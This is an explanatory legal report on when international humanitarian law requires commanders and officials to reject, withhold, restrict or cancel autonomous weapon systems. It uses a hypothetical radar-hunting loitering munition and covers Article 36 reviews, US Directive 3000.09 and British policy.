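# Human decisions to reject or withhold autonomous weapon systems under international humanitarian law

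## What it means to reject or withhold an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades. Before each use, people decide whether the weapon can do the job lawfully. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, sometimes requires them to decide that it cannot. Who can make that decision, and when, depends on how armed forces buy, approve and launch weapons.

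Suppose a commander's aircraft cannot cross a valley because the enemy has mobile air-defence radars somewhere in it. Their crews switch the truck-mounted radars on briefly, then switch them off and drive elsewhere, so pilots have no fixed point to aim at. A staff officer offers a loitering weapon, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target and then dives into it. The weapon carries a receiver and a stored pattern of radar emissions, called its target profile, and will strike anything in the valley that emits a matching signal. The valley also contains a town, a road along which civilians are leaving, and possibly some civilian equipment whose signals the staff have never recorded. The commander can launch the weapon, launch it within limits, or not launch it.

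The valley is invented, but weapons of this kind exist. The Israeli Harpy could already detect, attack and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote and strengthen IHL, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* as one that a person activates and that then applies force in response to sensor readings. The system, which need not use artificial intelligence, compares these readings, which may be of heat, shape, speed or an electromagnetic signal, with a generalised target profile. The user therefore knows what kind of thing will trigger a strike, but not which particular thing, nor exactly when or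 where.

Several such weapons are in service. Close-in weapon systems on warships fire at incoming missiles, and active protection systems on armoured vehicles fire at incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles, because the time between detection and impact is too short for a person to approve each shot. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) found that militaries restrict these defences to material targets of a predefined type, use them in a set place for a set period, and have a supervisor who can switch them off. Some loitering munitions search for targets, and most of those are also meant to have a human supervisor. Mines are the crudest case, since a footstep or a passing ship sets them off and nobody supervises them. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (Article 36, 2024) takes the same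 view. The US military excludes them from its rules on autonomy.

A targeting aid only provides advice, and a person chooses the target. For example, a program might analyze intercepted signals and drone footage and mark a field on the map where a radar was probably located a few minutes ago. An officer reviews the evidence and, if convinced, orders a strike on that field.

For the cases in between, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. A missile sent after the one radar truck that a drone filmed this morning is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same missile is autonomous if sent to find any radar of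 that model in the valley. It remains autonomous even if the commander entered the signal, the area and the hours. Under the draft characterisation in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), which came out of United Nations talks, a system can be autonomous even when a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

In practice, the distinction between a decision aid and an autonomous weapon is not always clear. If the officer approves every marker on the map without thinking, the aid is in effect selecting the targets, and Boulanin and colleagues describe such arrangements as AWS "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". Some weapons can also be used with or without autonomy, so a commander can refuse the autonomous mode and still use the weapon. For example, the US company Anduril sells Altius drones that can recognise and track targets by themselves, but Just Security reports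 that its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement.

### The law, the review and the phrase

IHL, also called the law of war, binds every party to an armed conflict. The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977. Some military powers, including the United States, have not joined it, but customary law still binds them. Three rules are the most important here. Distinction permits attacks only on lawful military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require the attacker to take all feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, which can include choosing a different weapon. These duties fall on people. In the ICRC's reading, whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand whether every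 strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active, because nobody will choose the individual targets later. A commander who cannot make that judgement may have no lawful choice under the treaty's articles on attacks except to refuse to use the weapon.

A legal review is a state's own check of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The reviewer looks at the weapon's normal or expected use, and so has to understand and predict what it will do. The state may approve a weapon with conditions. If someone later changes the weapon's function or effects, for example by updating the software that selects targets, the state has to review it again. The United States is not a party to the protocol but requires legal reviews of its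 autonomous weapons as a matter of policy. A reviewer can assess whether the radar hunter confuses military radars with civilian ones in general, but cannot know which radars will be switched on in a particular valley on a particular night.

States have never agreed what the diplomatic phrase "meaningful human control" means. Governments began expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms. Boulanin and colleagues recount that the idea of human control entered those talks early and shifted the discussion from technology and definitions to the role people play in using force. Campaigners made "meaningful human control" a minimum demand, with the word "meaningful" meant to exclude control that exists only on paper. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's *The human element in decisions about the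 use of force* (2020), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, most participants in the debate agreed that control should mean more than being able to abort an attack at the last moment.

The US military instead speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment", and UN drafts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The choice of words hardly matters to some campaigners. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), for example, treats the UN wording as an acceptable substitute. Governments are warier about what the words commit them to. The CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In explaining its willingness to join that consensus, Turkey said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard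 beyond existing IHL, according to another United Nations transcript.

### Where people can say no

By the time the radar hunter reaches the commander in the valley, other people have already had the chance to refuse it.

Defence officials, weapon testers and lawyers can first reject an autonomous weapon when the state is buying it and reviewing its legality. They have the design documents and test results, and they know what the manufacturer and the armed forces intend the weapon for. In the United States, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is in an exempt category, such as supervised defences against incoming attacks. A refusal at this stage applies to the whole force in every war until it is reversed.

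The senior commander for a theatre, the region where a military is fighting, decides with staff and legal advisers whether a weapon the military owns may be used in a particular campaign. The commander often does this through rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how troops may use force. The commander, staff and advisers know things that the purchasers could not, such as which radars the enemy has bought, what allied ships and civilian airports are transmitting, and where people live. A refusal binds every unit in the theatre until the senior commander lifts it. US combatant commanders, who run such theatres, can forbid a weapon that Washington has approved, but they may not use it in ways for which it was not tested and approved.

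During mission planning, the commander in the valley decides whether to use this weapon against these radars tonight. The commander has recent intelligence, some idea of where civilians are, a legal adviser if one is available, and a list of other ways to do the job. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* stresses how much commanders decide at this stage, since they choose whether to deploy an AWS at all and can confine it to a defined area, certain categories of target and a limited time. It also acknowledges that they rarely know fully how the system will perform or how the surroundings may change. A planned operation leaves time for analysis, while a target that appears suddenly may leave very little. A refusal at this point applies only to one mission, and the commander may well approve the same weapon the next day for use over open sea.

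Then someone has to activate the weapon. This may be the commander or an operator, who also monitors the weapon and, where possible, stops it. The operator has more recent information than anyone who made an earlier decision. For example, refugees may have entered the valley since the plan was signed, or the weather may have worsened. Refusing at this stage stops a single launch. The decision has unusual legal weight because, in the ICRC's view, each attack by an AWS begins at activation, even if the strike comes much later. On that view, a person who activates the weapon hoping to resolve doubtful cases afterwards has begun the attack without finishing the legal assessment. Others date the start of an attack differently.

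The last chance to refuse a strike comes while the weapon is circling. IHL requires those in charge to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. To do so, an operator needs a link to the weapon, a picture good enough to show that something is wrong, and time for the command to arrive. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between decision and execution at anything from milliseconds to minutes. Refusing at this stage prevents only strikes that have not yet happened. Some weapons also deactivate or destroy themselves when they stray outside their permitted area or time. This protects civilians, but it enforces a limit someone set earlier and involves no new decision to refuse.

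Later in this sequence, the people deciding know more about the place, but their refusal has a narrower effect. The purchasers, who have never seen the valley, can stop the weapon from being used anywhere, while the operator, who may be able to see it, can stop only one flight. Knowledge of the weapon does not increase in the same way, because the commander usually relies on records of tests done under conditions that may differ from tonight's. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human involvement at the earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use.

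### Four refusals and two claims about them

A state rejects a weapon when it refuses it for the whole force, either at purchase or at legal review. States can also reject a weapon together, as most of them did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A commander withholds a weapon by deciding not to use it in a particular operation, although it is available. For example, a commander who leaves a radar-hunting weapon unused in one operation has withheld it without judging the weapon in general.

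Restricting is a partial refusal. The commander might launch the radar hunter but limit it to the uninhabited end of the valley, a short period and a single strike. This refusal is easy to overlook because the commander still approves the launch, although a tight enough restriction may rule out most of what the weapon could do. Cancelling stops an attack for good after it has been ordered or begun, and suspending stops it until the situation is clearer. Unlike withholding, which always works because the weapon is never launched, both work only if the order gets through in time.

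People who argue about such decisions often conflate two claims. The first is that a refusal is a human decision about force. When the commander withholds the radar hunter, a person has decided, without any machine taking part, that this weapon will strike nothing in the valley. The second is that having the option to refuse puts later uses under human control. On this view, if the commander launches the weapon a week later and it strikes a radar that nobody had picked out, the strike was under human control because the commander could have said no. Someone can accept the first claim and deny the second, and much of the dispute is about whether one person exerts control at launch or control is spread over designers, commanders and operators.

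Different kinds of evidence bear on these decisions. Treaties can establish what the commander owes the people in the valley, but not what commanders actually do. National directives and negotiating records show who formally holds the authority and where governments disagree. Test data can show how often the weapon struck the wrong emitter on a range, though it may be unclear how closely the range resembled the valley. Case histories come closest to the real decision, but an unused weapon leaves less evidence than a strike does. Experiments can measure when people rely on a machine or overrule it, mostly without lives at stake, and surveys record what people think they would or should do. Whether the option to refuse amounts to control depends on what control means, so settling that question takes philosophical and legal argument as well as data.

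## When the law of war requires a commander not to use the weapon

The radar hunter will strike anything whose signal matches its target profile, and the commander knows too little about what else in the valley might match. Apart from the treaties on mines, IHL has no rules written for autonomous weapons, so any duty to withhold the radar hunter comes from the general rules on weapons and attacks, most of which are in Additional Protocol I. Lawyers mostly agree on what those rules say but disagree about how they apply when the person who launches a weapon does not choose what it hits.

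Most of the rules also bind states that never joined the protocol. Schmitt and Thurnher, who then taught at the US Naval War College, accepted in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that most of the protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities reflect customary law, although the United States is not a party. To identify customary rules, lawyers often use a numbered list that the ICRC published in 2005, which is not itself binding. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons, published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, pairs nearly every relevant treaty duty with a rule from that list.

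| Article of Additional Protocol I | Duty | Customary rule | Refusal it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | None cited | Reject or restrict |
| 51(4) | Launch no indiscriminate attack | 11 to 13 | Withhold or restrict |
| 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Launch no attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm | 14 and 18 | Withhold or restrict |
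| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military | 16 | Withhold until someone has checked |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take feasible precautions in choosing the weapon | 17 | Withhold in favour of another weapon |
| 57(2)(b) | Stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 19 | Cancel or suspend |

The ICRC cites only the treaty as the basis for legal reviews under Article 36. But it believes the obligation to respect IHL gives all parties to a conflict a more general duty to determine whether their weapons are capable of lawful use.

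### What a legal review leaves to the commander

If a legal review finds that a new weapon would be unlawful in all circumstances, the state must reject it. The ICRC would reject any weapon whose behaviour its users cannot understand, predict or explain, because nobody can direct such a weapon at a specific military objective. This would include weapons that keep learning after launch and complex swarms that may behave in ways nobody designed. States that are not party to Additional Protocol I would also have to refuse such weapons, since customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

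A review may find that a weapon would be prohibited only in "some circumstances". Suppose the reviewers discover that the radar hunter can tell military radars from ships' navigation radars, but not from one model of civilian weather radar. The state may still buy the weapon, but its forces may not use it where they would expect it to hit those weather radars. The obvious next step is to write that limit into the weapon's manual and the orders that govern its use, but Article 36 does not require the state to pass the finding on to the officer who will launch the weapon. A commander who never hears of the limit may break the rules on attacks without realising it.

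A favourable review means only that lawful uses exist, so the commander still has to work out whether tonight's use is one of them.

### When the attack begins

The remaining rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary. It is clear enough when an attack with a rifle happens. But a radar-hunting weapon may circle for hours before it dives, so the attack might begin at launch or at the dive. If the commander launches four of them together, the launches might be one attack or several.

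The ICRC treats each selection and striking of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that IHL requires people to make the legal assessments, and that they can only do so before activation because afterwards the weapon selects and strikes targets without them. It also points to the 1996 version of the CCW protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

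The commander must therefore judge every possible strike before activating the weapon, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike. The ICRC thinks commanders can do this only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) argues that nobody can complete these checks at activation. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and identifying the specific person or object the weapon will strike. The commander in the valley can do much of the first three for a given model of radar. But nobody can yet know which radar the weapon will strike, so Sari argues that the duty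 to verify continues after launch.

Sari reasons that a commander also cannot finish the proportionality assessment before finishing verification, because civilian harm can be weighed against military advantage only if the target is military. Sari then examines how the parts of verification divide between operator and machine, and what that means for the ICRC's position that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine, rather than concluding that no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful. This analysis exposes a weakness in the ICRC's first reason for treating activation as the start of the attack, which depends on the assumption that people must make every assessment themselves.

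According to Sari, an earlier study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) left several related questions open, including how far in advance a commander may make these assessments, how long they stay valid, and whether someone must keep them up to date. If an assessment made at dusk is no longer valid at midnight, the commander has to shorten the flight or have someone watch the valley. None of these views supports launching first and checking later, since the ICRC wants the checks finished before launch and Sari's argument adds further checks afterwards.

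### Indiscriminate attacks

Article 51(4) prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. It also prohibits attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at such an objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as IHL requires.

An enemy air-defence radar is relatively easy to classify as a military objective. Under Article 52, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A military radar qualifies by nature, so its status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. But a farm truck that soldiers have borrowed qualifies only through its use, so it stops qualifying when they return it. The ICRC warns that a weapon made to strike such trucks could easily strike similarly shaped trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

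The harder problem in the valley is that other equipment might also be transmitting. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what else could trigger it has launched an indiscriminate attack, which the ICRC compares to "blind firing". To avoid this, the commander must understand the weapon's sensors and target profile, how darkness and weather affect them, and how the enemy might deceive them. Because the staff have never recorded the signals of the civilian equipment, the commander has reason enough by this standard to withhold the radar hunter, or at least to keep it away from any place where that equipment might be.

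Wood, a military ethics researcher at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the principle governs attacks, not weapons, and that critics of autonomous weapons have misread it. A rifle cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian, and the law has never required it to. Missiles that home in on radars may hit civilian radar stations, but Wood concludes only that operators must know the risks in a given place. An autonomous anti-tank weapon might mistake construction vehicles for tanks. Wood thinks using it near such vehicles could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is vital, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians is not excessive. The ICRC would call the same attack indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes.

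Commentators disagree about what counts as incidental harm. If a bomb aimed at a barracks kills someone walking past, that person was not the target, and the death is incidental harm to be weighed against the military advantage. The case is less clear when a radar-hunting weapon dives into a weather radar. One could argue that the weapon has struck a civilian object as its target. Wood replies that a weapon cannot attack anything in the legal sense, because it only carries out a process. On this view, the attacker is the person who launched the weapon, who was aiming at a military objective.

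Wood's argument is most convincing when the commander has chosen a single objective, such as an enemy headquarters, and the weapon operates inside it. It is less convincing for a whole valley, which is not a military objective. Article 51(5)(a) also classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. A commander who sends the radar hunter over a town to find whatever radars are there risks doing something similar.

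The disagreement is greater when the targets are people. A soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium interpret it as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a wish to negotiate. Wood replies that IHL protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, such as by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, and that machines can recognise these gestures. Both accept that some uses against people would violate Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

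### Excessive civilian harm

The proportionality rule is the most explicit about withholding. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "refrain from deciding to launch" it if they expect it to be disproportionate.

The commander must estimate both the civilian harm and the military advantage before the attack. The harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, such as a strike cutting the power line to a hospital. The advantage has to be substantial and fairly close in time, so a vague hope of weakening enemy morale does not count.

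Whether an attack is lawful can depend on where and when the weapon strikes. Suppose an enemy radar truck spends the night in an empty quarry and the morning beside a road, among buses full of refugees. A strike in the quarry might harm no civilians, while the same strike beside the road might kill dozens. Under the ICRC's standard, if the commander can reasonably foresee the strike beside the road, and it would be excessive, the commander has to rule it out, even if most of the possible strikes would be lawful. This could mean launching only at night or excluding the road from the weapon's search area.

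There is a long-standing dispute about how to measure the advantage. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states hold that it is the advantage of the attack as a whole. This matters when the targets are radars. If four cover the valley, destroying one may achieve almost nothing, but destroying all four would let the aircraft through. The ICRC accepts that when loitering weapons strike radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, the attacker may assess each strike in light of that attack, but it insists that the attack must be a finite event with defined limits. A commander who kept radar hunters over the valley for a month, with no particular operation in mind, would have to justify each strike separately.

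The ICRC also recommends a new treaty that would allow the use of autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. Under the present rules, the town does not automatically make using the radar hunter in the valley unlawful, but it makes a lawful attack much harder to plan.

### How much the commander has to know

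Nobody can know everything that might happen in the valley, so Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, which comes from the postwar trial of German generals at Nuremberg. Under this rule, a court should judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time of the decision. An infantryman clearing a trench may see that an enemy soldier is helpless, while a pilot flying over it cannot, so the law expects less of the pilot. If the commander in the valley checks every available source and the weapon still hits a civilian radar that someone installed yesterday, the commander has not necessarily broken the law.

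In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher similarly thought that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, while others would be unlawful only if someone used them in breach of the rules on attacks. They were writing about weapons without human supervision, which they believed had not yet gone beyond the design stage.

These positions are closer to the ICRC's than they first appear. The ICRC wants the user to be "reasonably satisfied", rather than certain, that an attack will not be indiscriminate, and it limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable changes. Wood expects commanders to know what a weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and whether it is likely to hit civilians where they mean to use it.

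The ICRC and Wood still differ over a commander who has investigated but does not know what might trigger the weapon. The ICRC considers this a reason not to launch. Wood thinks a commander may sometimes use even a very limited weapon if failure could lead to a strategic disaster. The Rendulic rule does not settle the disagreement, because it protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, and a commander who knows that important information is missing can see the risk at the time.

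The commander must do what is "feasible" to get that information. The ICRC defines this as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. When Algeria joined the protocol, it declared that feasibility also depends on the information and means available, according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. If the staff have a drone that could record every signal in the valley for a day, and the operation can wait a day, the commander should send the drone. If the aircraft must cross within the hour to help surrounded soldiers, recording the signals first is probably not feasible.

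In the treaty text, the word "feasible" qualifies the duties to verify targets and to choose weapons carefully, but not the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks or the duty to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive harm. Lack of time may therefore excuse the commander from surveying the valley, but it does not permit an indiscriminate attack.

### Choosing another weapon, or stopping this one

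Even if using the radar hunter would otherwise be lawful, the commander must consider the alternatives. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires whoever plans the attack to take every feasible precaution, when choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimize incidental civilian harm.

The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from taking a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. Some autonomous weapons act too fast for anyone to intervene, or make it impossible to warn civilians. If the commander could feasibly reduce civilian harm by using a weapon that allows intervention or a warning, the law may require that weapon instead. The same applies when choosing between two autonomous weapons if an operator can quickly switch off only one of them. A timer that deactivates the weapon is useful, but in the ICRC's view it does not by itself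 satisfy the duty to take precautions.

In the valley, the commander might wait until a drone films one of the radar trucks and then fire a missile at that truck. The force might instead jam the radars while the aircraft cross, or send them round the valley. These alternatives count only if they are feasible. The force may have no jamming equipment, for example, or the longer route may take too much fuel. The commander may also consider the danger to the pilots. The article is about civilian harm, not human involvement, so a weapon that an operator can stop is preferable under this rule only if the ability to stop it is likely to reduce that harm.

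After the launch, Article 57(2)(b) requires the commander and the operator to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC describes this as a duty to do everything feasible to stop the attack, although the treaty does not use the word "feasible" here. How long the duty lasts depends on when the attack begins. If it begins at activation, the duty lasts for the whole flight, and an operator who sees refugees entering the valley may have to recall the weapon before it has detected any radar. If the attack began only once the weapon had found a target, there might be only seconds left to stop it.

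A commander cannot stop a weapon that has no communication link. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons need to be designed so that users can monitor and deactivate them in time. It says that those without this feature must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon. IHL does not ban artillery shells, which nobody can recall either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a loitering weapon may spend hours above a road where the traffic keeps changing. The longer the radar hunter flies without a link, the more the commander has to foresee at launch. If the commander cannot foresee enough, the options are to shorten the flight or not to launch.

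### When refusing the weapon could harm civilians

The duty to choose weapons carefully can also count against refusing to use an autonomous weapon. *Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller, 2022) argues that if an autonomous weapon is more likely than human soldiers to comply with IHL, a state that has the weapon will be legally required to use it. The paper bases this on Article 57(2)(a)(ii), which the ICRC also uses to argue for weapons that allow human intervention.

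They emphasise how often soldiers make mistakes, and report that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In one case, American soldiers saw women and girls cutting grass in an area where there had been attacks. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and assumed the women and girls were men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old. A machine would not be tired or afraid, and would not expect to find the enemy merely because it was in a combat zone.

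Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city that usually has between five and ten civilians inside. Destroying it is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would not be excessive. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone would probably kill between three and five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that using the bomb would be illegal unless military reasons made the drone unavailable in practice, for example because the attacker needed to keep it for a later mission.

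Withholding an autonomous weapon can breach the duty of precaution, but only in certain conditions. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) applies to how someone attacks and does not oblige anyone to attack. If the commander in the valley withholds the radar hunter and leaves the radars alone, he or she makes no attack and so does not breach this article. The commander could breach it by instead shelling the places where the radars might be hidden. Suppose the shelling was expected to kill about ten civilians and the radar hunter about two. If those estimates were sound, both attacks were otherwise lawful, and the radar hunter was a feasible choice, the commander should have used it.

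An autonomous weapon must also satisfy the other rules before it can be the better choice. Under Article 57(5), nothing in the article authorises attacks on civilians. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) proposes that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers. This may be reasonable as a minimum requirement, but it cannot be sufficient, because an indiscriminate attack is unlawful even if human soldiers would have done worse.

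Finally, someone has to show that the autonomous weapon would cause less harm, and Heller places that burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He expects machines to outperform soldiers fairly soon in some fighting in the air and at sea, but thinks close combat in cities may not be suitable for them for decades, if ever. If the burden is on the state, a commander without good comparative evidence has no duty to prefer the machine. In 2022, Trabucco and Heller wrote that nobody had systematically compared autonomous weapons with soldiers.

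Critics question the existing evidence. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object to Heller's use of a scanner that supposedly detects weapons with almost 95 per cent accuracy. The figure comes from a company's promotional video, and the scanner is meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. *Beyond the Ban* relies on the same product. Marta Bo also replied to Heller in the Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*. By Heller's account, Bo doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors without clear benchmarks for human decisions. Heller responds that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that soldiers, too, face situations for which nobody could have trained them.

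Schwarz and Renic also object on moral grounds. They believe a machine should not take over the decision to kill, because it has no conception of the value of life. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) likewise makes an argument that does not depend on whether machines can outperform people. Such arguments may persuade states to ban autonomous weapons, but they would not help a commander who had knowingly chosen a more harmful weapon, because the present treaty requires commanders to minimise civilian harm. Doubts about the evidence are more relevant to that commander, because the estimate of two deaths in the valley does not oblige anyone to use the radar hunter if it is only the manufacturer's guess.

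### Responsibility for approving the wrong weapon

Suppose the commander approves the radar hunter when the law required a refusal, and it kills civilians. The ICRC does not cover the problem of holding users to account in its paper, but it maintains that the people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack remain accountable for judging whether it is lawful. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to the conflict is also responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation for violations.

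Criminal responsibility is narrower. Under Article 85(3)(b), wilfully launching an indiscriminate attack, knowing it will cause excessive civilian harm, is a grave breach, and therefore a war crime, if the attack results in death or serious injury. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires the harm to be "clearly excessive".

The commander's knowledge is therefore very important. If the staff warned that the weapon would probably dive into a weather station full of people, and the commander launched it anyway, a prosecutor might have a strong case. A commander who never asked about civilian radars may have breached the duty to take precautions, but a prosecutor would find it harder to prove the knowledge that the crime requires. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the weapon struck a radar that nobody could reasonably have known about, there may be no violation.

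"Command responsibility" usually refers more specifically to superiors' responsibility for violations by their subordinates. Under Article 86(2), superiors can be responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a violation, and did not do everything feasible within their power to prevent or punish it. The commander who approves the radar hunter is directly responsible for that decision, because a weapon is not a subordinate. Article 86(2) matters more for officers above that commander. For example, a theatre commander who learns that units are launching radar hunters over towns without checking for civilian radars has to intervene.

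Wood argues that if an autonomous weapon is unsuitable for a task, the people who chose it are at fault, as they would be with any other weapon. Bo replies in the Harvard National Security Journal that gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes are inevitable. Such a gap can arise in the case of the commander who failed to ask about civilian radars, where the state may owe compensation for the deaths but no court can convict anyone of a crime.

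## What national rules and UN negotiations say about the decision before use

The general rules on attacks bind the commander in the valley, but each state decides which officials must approve a weapon like the radar hunter before it reaches the valley. Armed forces set out these approval requirements in their regulations, and governments have spent more than ten years in Geneva trying to agree on common wording. Their documents show who may refuse an autonomous weapon and on what grounds, but they don't show how often anyone refuses one.

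### Senior review in the United States

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Officials must first determine a weapon's category. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, missiles that an operator steers to the target, or cyber weapons.

Other systems must meet the directive's standards for design and testing but don't need approval from senior officials. These include semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle and loses its communications link, it must not start choosing its own targets. Supervised systems that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against very fast or numerous attacks are also exempt, provided they fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. The 2023 version extended this exemption to supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles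 and vessels. Autonomous jammers and other non-lethal, non-kinetic systems are exempt too if they act only against equipment.

The radar hunter fits none of these exemptions, because it searches for targets and destroys those it finds. It needs senior review twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At each stage, any one of the three officials can stop the weapon by withholding approval.

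At the first review, the reviewers mostly judge a design and a set of plans. They must find that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or request further input from the operator. The reviewers check that the design keeps the risk of unintended strikes low and that the planned tests are realistic. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary legal review.

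By the second review, the developers must have results showing that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and that trained operators can understand its displays and switch its functions on and off. Doctrine and training must be ready, and the lawyers must have finished their review. A reviewer could reasonably refuse the radar hunter at this point if nobody had tested it against decoys or the civilian radars it was likely to encounter. If engineers later change the software, they have to test it again.

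In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirements of the senior review, except for the legal review. The waiver is most likely to matter in wartime, when commanders want new weapons quickly and testers have the least time.

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said that the right level varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the type of fighting, and may differ between functions of a single weapon. It added that people can exercise judgment over the use of force through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, even if they do not control it manually.

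The phrase mainly requires designers to leave room for people to exercise judgment. Commanders have a separate duty to use the weapon with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The phrase itself therefore does not prevent a US commander from studying the valley at noon, limiting the radar hunter to one end of it for two hours, and launching it without looking at any of the radars it later finds. It also does not oblige the commander to accept the weapon because three officials in Washington approved it.

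These rules may soon change. President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), in which the Indian news agency IANS summarizes Washington Post reporting.

### British and Dutch approaches

The British Ministry of Defence regulates by technology more than by type of weapon. Its JSP 936, published in November 2024, covers artificial intelligence across the armed forces, from office software to weapons. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upwards. These requirements give officials grounds to refuse a system that might pass a purely legal review, for example because its users would not understand it well enough.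 But a weapon that finds radars only by comparing signals with a stored list might not count as artificial intelligence, whereas the American directive would apply to it however it worked.

In a 2022 policy statement, the UK Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepted that people could provide this involvement either by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The British and American positions on setting limits beforehand are close, though the two countries use different terms.

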